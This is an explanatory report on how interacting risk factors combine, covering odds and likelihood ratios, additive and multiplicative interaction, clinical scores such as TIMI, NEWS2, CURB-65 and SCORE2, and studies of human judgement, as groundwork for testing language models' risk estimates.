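# How Well Language Models Combine Interacting Risk Factors

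## What it means for risk factors to combine

A risk factor is a fact about a person that changes the probability of a bad outcome, such as their age, a symptom, a test result, or a medicine they take. It doesn't have to cause the outcome. A symptom counts because it changes what an informed observer should expect. Nurses and doctors rarely face one risk factor at a time, and a person with several can be in serious danger even if none is alarming alone. People now also describe their symptoms to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, so it matters whether these programs respond to the combination of risk factors or only to each one separately.

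In an invented case, a 66-year-old woman phones a clinic on the third day of a cough. Her temperature is 38.2 °C, and she takes steroid tablets for arthritis, which weaken the body's defences against infection. Since yesterday she has had to stop for breath halfway up the stairs. The combination of fever, new breathlessness and weakened defences means she should see a doctor the same day. A nurse who considered each fact separately might instead tell her to rest and call back, because fever is common with a cough, many people her age take steroids, and a chest cold can leave anyone a little breathless.

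### Odds, log-odds and likelihood ratios

Putting numbers on the case starts with the base rate, which is the probability of the outcome before anyone considers the person's risk factors. Suppose that 2% of people who phone this clinic with a cough are in hospital within a week, and that the clinic arranges an urgent visit for any caller whose risk is above 20%. (These figures are as invented as the caller.)

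The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a risk of 2% is odds of 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. The likelihood ratio of a finding is the number by which it multiplies those odds. *Refining clinical diagnosis with likelihood ratios* (2005) calculates it by dividing the percentage of ill people who have the finding by the percentage of well people who have it. If 60% of the callers who end up in hospital have a fever, and 20% of the others do, fever has a likelihood ratio of 3.

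With several findings, the ratios multiply one after another. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, give the rule as

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

and a probability comes back out as odds / (1 + odds). The rule holds only if the findings are conditionally independent. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, explain the condition this way: among people who have the disease, knowing one result tells you nothing about the other, and the same is true among people who do not have it. Many researchers prefer to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition. A likelihood ratio of 3 adds 1.10 to the log-odds, whatever they were before.

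Suppose the caller's fever, steroids and breathlessness each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and are conditionally independent.

| Risk factors counted | Odds | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0204 | −3.89 | 2.0% |
| One | 0.0612 | −2.79 | 5.8% |
| Two | 0.1837 | −1.69 | 15.5% |
| All three | 0.5510 | −0.60 | 35.5% |

Only the full set of factors takes her past the clinic's 20% threshold. Each factor multiplies the odds already there, so the same likelihood ratio that adds less than 4 percentage points at the start adds 20 when it comes last. Adding up the separate increases in probability gives a much lower answer. One factor alone raises the risk by 3.8 points, three such increases come to 11.3, and adding those to the initial 2% gives 13.3%, so she would stay at home.

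Verbal labels for single findings can hide how large their combined effect is. Parikh and colleagues reproduce a common scale on which a likelihood ratio between 2 and 5 is a "small increase" in the likelihood of disease and one above 10 is large and often conclusive. Each of the caller's three factors is small on that scale, but the product of their likelihood ratios is 27. The base rate matters just as much. With the same three factors, a caller's risk is 5.1% if the base rate in their population is 0.2%, and 75% if it is 10%.

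For a calculation with published ratios, Parikh and colleagues use glaucoma, an eye disease with a base rate of about 2.5% among people over 40 in southern India. Raised eye pressure has a likelihood ratio of 6.25, a damaged optic disc 20, and an abnormal scan of the nerve fibres 20. They arrive at 16% after the pressure reading, 79% after the disc examination and 98.7% after the scan. (They round the starting odds up from 0.026 to 0.03. Without the rounding the figures are 13.8%, 76.2% and 98.5%.)

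Such a calculation counts the same evidence twice when findings are correlated for some reason other than the outcome. In patients with suspected pneumonia, for example, bluish skin and a low oxygen reading are correlated because both come from a shortage of oxygen in the blood. Newman and Kohn reanalyse ultrasound data on 5,556 fetuses, in which two signs of Down syndrome had likelihood ratios of 7.0 and 27.8. Multiplying these gives a ratio of 194 and a risk of 92.5%, but the actual ratio for fetuses with both signs was 68.8, which gives a risk of 81%.

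### Accumulation, interaction and conjunction rules

The caller is in danger because several moderate factors together produce a high risk, even though none changes the effect of another. Fever, for example, triples her odds whether or not she takes steroids.

Interaction means that one factor changes the size of another's effect. If fever tripled the odds for people who take no steroids but multiplied them by 9 for people who do, fever and steroids would interact. A conjunction rule is stricter, since it applies only when several conditions all hold. Under this rule, a caller's risk would stay at 2% with any one or two of the three factors and jump only with all three.

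The usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression, has room for all of these. For two factors F and S, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, it is

log-odds = a + b·F + c·S + d·F·S

In pure accumulation, b and c are positive and d is zero. If d is not zero, the factors interact on the odds scale. A conjunction rule is the extreme case of interaction, where b and c are zero and the whole effect comes from d. Accumulation and a conjunction rule can assign the same 35.5% to the caller with all three factors, and they differ only for callers who have some of the factors but not others. A correct answer for the caller with all three is therefore weak evidence of how a person or model reached it.

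Claims about interaction also need a scale. Write RR10 and RR01 for the risk ratios of people with only one of the factors, and RR11 for people with both, each compared with people who have neither. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, set out the two standard measures. On the additive scale, the measure is the relative excess risk due to interaction:

RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1

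This is zero when the extra risk from both factors is exactly the sum of the extra risks from each. The multiplicative measure is

RR11 / (RR10 × RR01)

and equals 1 when the risk ratios simply multiply. The first three rows below use their data, of which the lung cancer figures come from real workers and the other two sets are made up for teaching. The last row takes two of the caller's factors and treats 2% as the risk of people with neither.

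| Example | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | RERI | Multiplicative measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer: smoking, asbestos | 0.11% | 0.95% | 0.67% | 4.50% | 27.2 | 0.78 |
| Teaching example A | 2% | 7% | 5% | 10% | 0 | 0.57 |
| Teaching example B | 2% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 1.5 | 1 |
| Two of the caller's factors | 2% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 15.5% | 3.0 | 0.93 |

Smoking and asbestos interact positively on one scale and negatively on the other. Example A has interaction only on the multiplicative scale and example B only on the additive one. The results can differ because the additive scale compares the joint risk with a sum and the multiplicative scale compares it with a product. If the risk ratios multiply exactly, so that RR11 = RR10 × RR01, then RERI equals (RR10 − 1) × (RR01 − 1), which is zero only if one of the factors has no effect. Two factors that both affect risk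 must therefore interact on at least one scale, which is why VanderWeele and Knol call the bare statement that an interaction exists on some scale "relatively uninteresting".

By construction, the factors in the caller's row do not interact on the odds scale, yet their RERI is 3.0. *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* notes that multiplying RERI by the background risk converts it to an absolute risk, which here is about 6 percentage points. Accumulation alone can therefore raise the joint risk well above the sum of the factors' separate effects. So a language model whose estimates rise faster than a sum has not necessarily picked up any interaction beyond accumulation.

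Two risk factors can also be more dangerous together when they show no interaction on the multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of factor V Leiden, an inherited clotting mutation, and oral contraceptives. These show almost no multiplicative interaction, since the pill multiplies the risk of a clot by about the same number in carriers and non-carriers. But carriers start with roughly seven times the risk, so the same multiplier adds far more to their risk. The additive scale is usually the better one for deciding who needs help. VanderWeele and Knol also describe a separate, causal kind of interaction, in which some people would get the disease if exposed to both factors but not if exposed to only one. This is the closest biological counterpart to a conjunction rule, but a statistical interaction alone does not establish it.

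### Two shortcuts and the answers they give

A judge who does not combine the factors properly is probably using a simpler rule. Under the strongest-factor rule, the judge bases the estimate on the most alarming factor alone. Under averaging, the judge uses the mean strength of all the factors, so adding a weak factor to a strong one lowers the estimate. Both rules give definite numerical predictions. In the table, averaging means taking the mean of the log likelihood ratios, and the base rate is 2% throughout.

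| Likelihood ratios present | Correct combination | Adding the separate increases | Strongest factor | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 15.5% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 35.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| 10, 2 | 29.0% | 18.9% | 16.9% | 8.4% |

When the caller's risk factors are all equally strong, both shortcuts make the same error and leave her estimated risk at 5.8%, however many factors she has. When the factors differ in strength, the shortcuts give different estimates. If a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 is joined by one with a ratio of 2, the correct risk rises from 16.9% to 29.0%. The strongest-factor rule leaves the estimate at 16.9%. Averaging the two log likelihood ratios halves it to 8.4%, because their mean corresponds to a ratio of only 4.5. Averaging the two separate probabilities (16.9% and 3.9%) instead gives 10.4%.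 Any such average lies between the risks the two findings give separately, but the correct risk here is higher than both.

The direction of the change is thus more telling than its size. Lopes (1985), in *Averaging rules and adjustment processes in Bayesian inference*, makes the point with a bag of poker chips that is either 70% red or 70% blue. A sample of seven red chips and one blue is strong evidence for the mostly red bag. A further sample of five red and three blue is weaker evidence for the same bag, so confidence should go up again. A person who averages will revise it down. This test needs no agreement about exact probabilities, which is useful when nobody knows the true likelihood ratios. (Psychologists have found a good deal of averaging in people.)

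*Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) presents a puzzle in which the shortcuts produce larger errors. One newborn in a hundred has a genetic trait. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are conditionally independent, and a baby tests positive on both. The probability that the baby has the trait is 98.3%, but averaging gives 45% and the strongest-factor rule gives 70%. The paper presents this as two weak signals of a rare event adding up to strong evidence, but neither signal is weak when measured by its likelihood ratio. Test B raises the probability from 1% to 20%, which takes a ratio of about 25, and test A raises it from 1% to 70%, which takes a ratio of about 231. A factor can be strong evidence even when it leaves the risk low in absolute terms, and people who look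 only at the resulting percentage will miss that.

The strongest-factor rule is not always foolish. Some clinical rules call for action if any one of several findings is present, and there a single finding really does settle the matter. Correlated findings give it another defence. Holleman and Simel (1997), in *Quantitative assessments from the clinical examination*, compared ways of predicting airflow limitation in the lungs from a physical examination. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher estimate than a patient without it (0.5 is guessing). Multiplying the likelihood ratios of all seven findings scored 0.69. Using only the single best finding scored 0.75, and three findings chosen by logistic regression scored 0.79, a difference from the single finding that was not statistically significant. So double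 counting can do more harm than leaving findings out. I would not stretch this very far, though, because

 the area under the curve measures only how well a method ranks patients. A method can rank them tolerably and still put a patient with many findings at 6% when the true risk is 35%.

### Asking a language model for a risk judgement

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far, and writes by picking one after another. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* formally defines the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-word probabilities. To get a risk judgement from a model, a researcher describes a case and asks for a category such as "see a doctor today", a phrase such as "unlikely", or a percentage. The description can supply the base rate and the reliability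 of each piece of evidence, so that one exact answer exists, as in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), or it can leave the model to rely on what it learned in training. Phrases must be converted to numbers before they can be compared with a figure like 35.5%, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had models convert eleven of them, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. The way a percentage is requested also affects the answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared requests for one number with requests for several, and found that asking for a weight beside each of several estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems with a known answer. Researchers can also ignore the stated answer and use the probabilities that the model gave to the possible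 answer words. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, these probabilities were much better than GPT-4o's stated confidence at predicting whether it had answered an exam question correctly (areas under the curve of 0.87 and 0.70). But the chance that an answer is right is not the chance that a patient will come to harm, and *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) warns in its subtitle that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability".

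## What patient data and validated risk scores show

The caller's likelihood ratios were fictional, but a risk score is fitted to the outcomes of real patients. It is a formula or points table that combines several factors into one estimate. To build one, researchers record details about a group of people, called a cohort, and follow their outcomes for a fixed time. A regression then finds the weight for each factor that best matches who had the outcome. Because the regression estimates all the weights together, it divides the shared association with the outcome between findings that usually occur in the same patients. This avoids much of the double counting that comes from multiplying separately published likelihood ratios.

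Regression weights are awkward to use at a bedside. To make a points score, researchers divide the weights by a common amount and round them to whole numbers. The rounding loses some accuracy, but it lets a nurse add up the score mentally.

Validation checks a risk score's discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks people by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, often called the c-statistic in this literature. Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match the observed rates. If 100 people each have an estimated risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. The best check uses patients whose data were not used to fit the score, because a regression also fits chance patterns in its own cohort.

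### Seven equal points: the TIMI score

Antman and colleagues published the TIMI score in 2000. It is for people in hospital with unstable angina, or with a heart attack that does not produce the ST elevation on an electrocardiogram (ECG) typical of a completely blocked artery. The score estimates the chance that within 14 days the patient will die, have a new heart attack, or need an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart.

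The data came from a trial of two blood thinners. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* describes how the researchers took the 1,957 patients in one arm of the trial and examined twelve candidate factors. Seven remained statistically significant when the regression considered them together:

- age 65 or over
- at least three classic risk factors for coronary disease, such as smoking, diabetes and high cholesterol
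- a known narrowing of at least 50% in a coronary artery
- aspirin use in the past seven days
- severe angina in the past 24 hours (at least two episodes)
- a shift of at least 0.5 mm in the ST segment of the ECG, in either direction
- raised blood markers of damage to the heart muscle

Aspirin use is on the list even though aspirin helps prevent heart attacks. People who already take it often have a history of heart disease, and these patients fell ill despite taking it. Aspirin use is therefore a risk factor that does not cause the outcome.

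*The thrombolysis in myocardial infarction risk score in unstable angina* reports that the seven factors had similar weights in the regression, so the researchers gave each factor one point and added up the points. The event rates below are Antman's, as reproduced in MSD Manuals' *Risk of Adverse Events at 14 Days in Unstable Angina or NSTEMI*. The other columns are calculated from those rates.

| Points | Event rate | Odds | Rise from the row above | Odds multiplied by |
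|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 4.7% | 0.049 | | |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.091 | 3.6 points | 1.8 |
| 3 | 13.2% | 0.152 | 4.9 points | 1.7 |
| 4 | 19.9% | 0.248 | 6.7 points | 1.6 |
| 5 | 26.2% | 0.355 | 6.3 points | 1.4 |
| 6 or 7 | 40.9% | 0.692 | 14.7 points | 1.9 |

Accumulation is enough to explain the pattern in the table, without the factors reinforcing one another. The steps in percentage points grow about fourfold down the table, but the multipliers in the last column show no upward trend. Multiplying the odds by a constant 1.58 per point, chosen to match the rates at 2 and 5 points, gives 12.5% at 3 points and 18.4% at 4, close to the real 13.2% and 19.9%.

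Some TIMI factors could still interact. There are 35 different ways to score 3 points, and the table gives only one average rate for all of them, which could hide a pair of factors that is particularly dangerous together. The score also contains a small interaction, because its second item gives a point only to patients with at least three classic risk factors. Smoking therefore adds one point for a patient with two other classic risk factors but nothing for a patient with one.

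The researchers validated the score on the other arm of the same trial and on both arms of a second trial, ESSENCE. *Application of Modern Clinical Risk Scores in the Global Assessment of Risks* gives the group sizes as 1,953, 1,564 and 1,607. Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form*, a teaching appraisal, rated the original study at the lowest level of evidence for a clinical rule because it relied on existing trial data, but noted that later researchers had tested the score prospectively. The c-statistic in the original trial was only 0.65, and even among patients with 6 or 7 points, most have no event within the two weeks.

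### Thresholds and single extreme values: NEWS2 and CURB-65

Hospitals also need to decide when a nurse should call a doctor. Many in Britain use a score called NEWS2. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets it out as a standard way to assess how ill a patient is. Each vital sign scores 0 to 3 depending on how far it is from normal, and patients on extra oxygen get another 2 points.

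Suppose the caller with the cough is now in hospital, and the patient in the next bed is breathing very fast but has otherwise normal readings. Both patients' measurements are invented, and the points come from the College's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Measurement | Caller | Points | Other patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 | 97% | 0 |
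| Air or oxygen | Air | 0 | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 | 125 | 0 |
| Pulse | 98 | 1 | 84 | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C | 1 | 37.0 °C | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | | 3 |

None of the caller's readings scores more than 2, and four are only slightly abnormal. Her total is still above the first threshold in *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), which calls for an urgent response at a score of 5 or 6, and an urgent or emergency response from a team with critical care skills at 7 or more. A judge using the strongest-factor rule would put the other patient first.

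NEWS2 does allow for that rule. A total of 3 normally means checks every four to six hours, but a score of 3 on any single measurement triggers hourly checks, and *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to inform the medical team, who review the patient. The exception can only raise the level of care, so it cannot make one normal reading cancel out several abnormal ones. How much it adds is uncertain. *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (2015) compared the 24-hour risk of serious outcomes at totals of 3, 4 and 5, with and without a single score of 3, and concluded that the total was the better guide.

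The NEWS2 chart also contains an interaction. It has a second oxygen scale for patients with a target saturation of 88–92%, mostly people with chronic lung disease for whom too much oxygen is dangerous. On this scale, a saturation of 97% scores 0 if the patient is breathing ordinary air. If the patient is on extra oxygen, the same reading scores 3 and the oxygen itself adds 2, for a total of 5 points, which is enough for an urgent response. Unlike most of the chart, this scale tests whether someone can account for an interaction, because someone who had memorised a fixed score for each reading would miss the danger.

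CURB-65, a score for pneumonia, has simpler items. *The Usefulness of Confusion, Urea, Respiratory Rate, and Shock Index* lists its five criteria, each worth one point: confusion, urea above 7 mmol/L, at least 30 breaths a minute, blood pressure below 90 systolic or no higher than 60 diastolic, and age 65 or over. If the caller has pneumonia and her urea and diastolic pressure are normal, she scores 1 out of 5, for her age.

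Yes-or-no items like these discard the kind of evidence that her case depends on. A 64-year-old with a urea of 7.0, 29 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 90/61 scores 0 on CURB-65. If he were a year older and took one more breath a minute, he would score 2, a common cut-off for intermediate risk. If a language model rated the 64-year-old as high risk, its rating would differ from CURB-65 and could well be right. Agreement with a score is a fair measure of whether a model can apply the score, but it is less reliable for measuring how well the model judges a patient's risk.

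### An equation with interaction terms: SCORE2

European guidelines use SCORE2 to estimate the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death in people aged 40 to 69. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (2021), by the SCORE2 working group, derived the score from 45 cohorts with 677,684 participants and 30,121 cardiovascular events. Earlier research had found that the usual risk factors matter less, in relative terms, as people get older. The working group therefore included an interaction between age and each of the other risk factors.

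The weights are logarithms of hazard ratios, where the hazard is the rate at which events occur over time. (The method also allows for people who die of something else first.) Using the coefficients in the paper's supplement, the sum for a man without diabetes is

x = 0.3742·A + 0.6012·S + 0.2777·B + 0.1458·C − 0.2698·H − 0.0755·A·S − 0.0255·A·B − 0.0281·A·C + 0.0426·A·H

Here A is (age − 60) / 5, S is 1 for a smoker and 0 otherwise, B is (systolic pressure − 120) / 20, C is total cholesterol minus 6, and H is (HDL cholesterol − 1.3) / 0.5. Two further steps turn x into a risk:

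unadjusted risk = 1 − 0.9605^exp(x)

regional risk = 1 − exp(−exp(a + b × ln(−ln(1 − unadjusted risk))))

The constants a and b adjust the result to the rate of cardiovascular disease in the man's part of Europe. In low-risk countries they are −0.5699 and 0.7476.

The paper's example is a 50-year-old smoker with a systolic pressure of 140, total cholesterol of 5.5 and HDL cholesterol of 1.3. For him A is −2, so the interaction between age and smoking adds 0.151 to the 0.6012 for smoking. His x is 0.2315, which gives an unadjusted risk of 5.0% and a regional risk of 5.9%, the figure in the paper. At 69, A is 1.8 and the interaction subtracts 0.136. The table compares the two ages at the same blood pressure and cholesterol. The last row shows what would happen if smoking had the same relative effect at 69 as at 50.

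| Man in a low-risk country | Non-smoker | Smoker | Difference | Hazard ratio for smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 50 | 3.4% | 5.9% | 2.5 points | 2.12 |
| Age 69 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 3.6 points | 1.59 |
| Age 69, smoking effect as at 50 | 9.3% | 15.7% | 6.4 points | 2.12 |

Smoking multiplies the older man's hazard by a smaller factor than a younger man's, but it adds more to his absolute risk. Its interaction with age is therefore negative on the multiplicative scale and positive on the additive scale.

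The interaction is real but fairly small compared with the accumulation. Leaving it out would raise the older smoker's estimated risk from 12.9% to 15.7%. A researcher who accepts any answer within three percentage points of SCORE2 could not tell whether a language model had accounted for this interaction. Discrimination is an even less sensitive check. When the working group removed both cholesterol measures from the equation, the C-index (the c-statistic for outcomes that unfold over time) fell by only 0.0078, so a model could leave out cholesterol and still rank patients almost as well.

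The three points scores and this equation mostly measure how risk factors add up. Someone can reproduce the whole TIMI event-rate table by counting items, without knowing whether one factor changes the effect of another. Agreement with a score can therefore show that a language model does more than pick out the strongest factor, but not necessarily that it reasons about interactions. Testing for that reasoning requires cases where the interaction noticeably changes the answer, such as the NEWS2 patient on too much oxygen.

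### Asbestos and smoking

The best-known example of interacting risk factors comes from insulation workers. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979) followed 17,800 members of an insulators' union in the United States and Canada from 1967 to 1976. For comparison they used more than 73,000 men from a large American Cancer Society study who had worked with dust, fumes or chemicals but not as asbestos insulators. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates* reproduces their results in rounded form. The unrounded rates are these:

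| Group | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 11.3 | 1 |
| Asbestos only | 58.4 | 5.17 |
| Smoking only | 122.6 | 10.85 |
| Both | 601.6 | 53.24 |

If the extra deaths from each exposure added up, men with both would die at a rate of 169.7. The actual rate is more than three times that. The relative excess risk due to interaction is 53.24 − 10.85 − 5.17 + 1, or 38.2. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) divides the 53-fold risk in the same way: 1 for background, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for both together.

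The interaction almost vanishes on the multiplicative scale. Multiplying 10.85 by 5.17 gives 56.1, slightly more than the observed 53.24, so the interaction measure is 0.95. A regression on the log scale would fit these rates well without an interaction term. As a test of language models, this textbook case of interaction is therefore also a case of accumulation, because a model could get the joint risk about right by multiplying the two separate effects, without knowing how asbestos and smoke act on the lung.

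Smoking and asbestos probably alter each other's effects. Klebe and colleagues cite evidence that smoke makes it harder for the lungs to clear asbestos fibres, and that the fibres increase the uptake of carcinogens from smoke. A multiplicative measure close to 1 does not rule out such a biological interaction.

The size of the joint effect is less certain than the table suggests. Only 891 of the insulators with a known smoking history and at least 20 years since their first exposure had never smoked regularly. The fivefold risk from asbestos alone is based on just four lung cancer deaths in this group, as recorded on death certificates. Later findings mostly lie between the additive and multiplicative predictions. A meta-analysis of 17 studies, *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, found a multiplicative measure of 0.91 in case-control studies and 0.51 in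 cohort studies, with more than additive risk in both. In *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis*, the joint effect in men was also more than additive and did not differ significantly from multiplicative.

A newer study of insulators by Markowitz and colleagues, reviewed by Klebe and colleagues, suggests that results vary partly because the way the two risks combine depends on whether the men have asbestosis (scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos). Among men without asbestosis, the rate ratios were 3.6 for asbestos, 10.3 for smoking and 14.4 for both, which is close to additive. Among men with asbestosis, they were 7.4, 10.3 and 36.8, which is well above additive. Critics have disputed the study, and Klebe and colleagues think the multiplicative model best fits the evidence as a whole.

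### Rutter and cumulative risk in childhood

Rutter (1979), in *Protective Factors in Children's Responses to Stress and Disadvantage*, counted six family adversities among ten-year-olds on the Isle of Wight and in inner London: severe marital discord, low social status, overcrowding or a large family, a father with a criminal record, a mother with a psychiatric disorder, and the child's admission into local authority care. Children with one adversity were no more likely to have a psychiatric disorder than children with none. The rate was about 2% in these two groups together and about 20% among children with four or more.

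This result could reflect either a strong interaction, in which a single adversity does no harm by itself and only the combination is dangerous, or an accumulation of separate effects. A factor that doubled a risk of 1% would affect only one more child in a hundred, which a study of this size could easily miss. When the starting risk is low, accumulation would also produce the sharp rise at higher counts.

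Many later researchers adopted the count, scoring each adversity 0 or 1 and adding up the scores. *When More Is Not Better* (Appleyard and colleagues, 2005) tested whether behaviour problems jump at some number of early risks or rise steadily with each one, and the data favoured the steady rise. The count ignores how severe each adversity was and cannot represent an interaction between two of them. According to the review *Cumulative Risk and Child Development* (Evans, Li and Whipple, 2013), it remains popular because models that include all the possible interactions need far more children than most studies have. The success of the count is therefore only weak evidence that childhood adversities do not interact, because few studies could have detected an interaction.

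### Where scores stop working

A risk score reflects the base rate of the population used to produce it. The 50-year-old smoker whose risk is 5.9% in a low-risk European country has a risk of 14.0% in a very high-risk one, with the same blood pressure and cholesterol. For a woman with the same profile, the risks are 4.2% and 13.7%. A test question that asks for a SCORE2 estimate therefore has no single right answer unless it names the country.

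Some patients have no valid score on a given risk equation. MDCalc's *Systematic Coronary Risk Evaluation 2 (SCORE2)* warns against using the equation for people with diabetes, severe kidney disease or existing cardiovascular disease, among others. Another equation may cover them, but it uses different inputs and is based on a different population. For example, the American PREVENT equations apply from age 30 to 79, as *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention* notes.

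Thresholds also transfer poorly between settings. *Validity of Pneumonia Severity Assessment Scores in Africa and South Asia* pooled studies of CURB-65 and found that a score of 3 or more identified 70% of the patients who died, with a confidence interval from 25% to 94%. A version without the urea test, for clinics without a laboratory, identified only 9% at the same cut-off. Part of the reason is that 3 points are harder to reach with four items than with five.

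Suicide is hard to predict even in a well-chosen population. Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, analysed 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Most of these studies examined factors one at a time, so a good combination of factors might still predict these outcomes much better.

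Combining risk factors has improved suicide prediction less than one might hope. Large and colleagues (2016) pooled studies that had used several factors to sort psychiatric patients into higher and lower risk groups. The high-risk groups contained 56% of the patients who later died by suicide and 21% of those who did not. The combined factors therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2.7, lower than that of the caller's fever alone. About 5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide over roughly five years.

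Newer statistical models rank people by suicide risk better than older ones. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, a review by Belsher and colleagues (2019), most models had an area under the curve of at least 0.80. But suicide is so rare that, for most of the models predicting death, still no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide.

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes, and to assess each person's needs and how to keep them safe instead. A researcher can still check whether a language model treats a case as more serious when warning signs are added, but there is no validated total score to compare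 the model's estimate with.

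## How clinicians and other people combine warning signs

Where no validated score exists, researchers can compare a language model's judgements with those of doctors and other people, although human judgement is an uneven standard. Psychologists have studied human judgement since the 1950s, mostly by giving people cases built from known facts, which they call cues, and working out how each person weighed them.

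### Fitting a formula to a judge

Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968) asked radiologists to judge from the signs on an X-ray whether gastric ulcers were malignant. They used a factorial design, which tests all combinations of the chosen factors, and analysed each radiologist's answers separately. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports that the radiologists often read signs in combination, but that a weighted sum of the separate signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

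Slovic then tried the method on two stockbrokers. One broker chose eleven facts about a company, such as its dividend yield and the trend in its profits, and Slovic gave each fact two levels. Every possible combination would have required 2,048 companies, so he used a balanced set of 128. The brokers rated each company on a nine-point scale from "strong recommendation not to buy" to a strong recommendation to buy.

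| | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by main effects | 72% | 80% |
| Variance explained by interactions | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions as a share of all effects, by size | 27% | 19% |

The last two rows differ because the variance an effect explains depends on the square of its size, so an interaction a third as large as a main effect explains only a ninth as much variance. Slovic thought an effect's size was a better psychological measure than the variance it explains, and the brokers' interactions look like real reasoning. Broker A, for example, took rising sales volume as a good sign when the share price was rising and a bad sign when it was falling.

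Broker A had asked for all eleven facts, but only six had a significant main effect on his ratings. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries found a similar pattern among general practitioners. Harries fitted a regression to each doctor's judgements of coronary risk and prescribing decisions, and about four of the 12 or 13 available cues influenced the average doctor. A regression can miss a cue with a small weight, so the true number may be higher. A doctor who underestimates the danger to a patient with eight risk factors may simply not have taken four of them into account.

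### Why a sum fits people who look for patterns

Experts usually say that they read patterns, and they may be right even when a weighted sum fits their decisions well. For example, a nurse might send callers to a doctor only if they have both fever and breathlessness. If her decision is scored as 1 for "see a doctor" and 0 otherwise, her answers over the four possible combinations are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Fever explains a third of the variance, breathlessness another third, and their interaction the last third. A sum of separate effects therefore accounts for two thirds of the variance in her decisions, even though she never adds anything up. If her rule required three conditions, the separate effects would still explain 43%.

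Slovic's design also hid most effects that depend on three or more facts at once, because it used only 128 of the 2,048 companies and left those effects in the error term. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), the psychologist Paul Hoffman called formulas of this kind "paramorphic", meaning that they predict a judge's answers without necessarily describing the thinking behind them. The same caution applies to a regression fitted to a language model's answers.

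### Averaging and irrelevant details

The ratings cannot show whether the brokers added or averaged, because an average of eleven facts is their sum divided by eleven. An experimenter has to vary the number of facts to tell the two rules apart. Norman Anderson did this in the 1960s by asking people how much they would like a stranger described by a few adjectives. Two very favourable adjectives produced a better impression than two very favourable and two mildly favourable ones, whereas the longer description would have produced the better impression if people had been adding.

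Four very favourable adjectives did, however, produce a better impression than two, which a plain average cannot explain. Anderson's solution was to include a neutral first impression in the average. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, writes the rule as

R = w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₀ is the neutral starting value, the other s terms are the values of the facts, and the weights w add up to 1. Each further fact of the same strength makes the neutral start count for less, so the judgement creeps upward. It can never pass the value of the facts themselves. With equal weights, and the base rate as the neutral start, this rule would put the caller with the cough at 3.4%, 4.1% and 4.4% as her three risk factors came in, when her true risk is 35.5%. An estimate that rises with every warning sign is thus no proof that the judge has escaped averaging.

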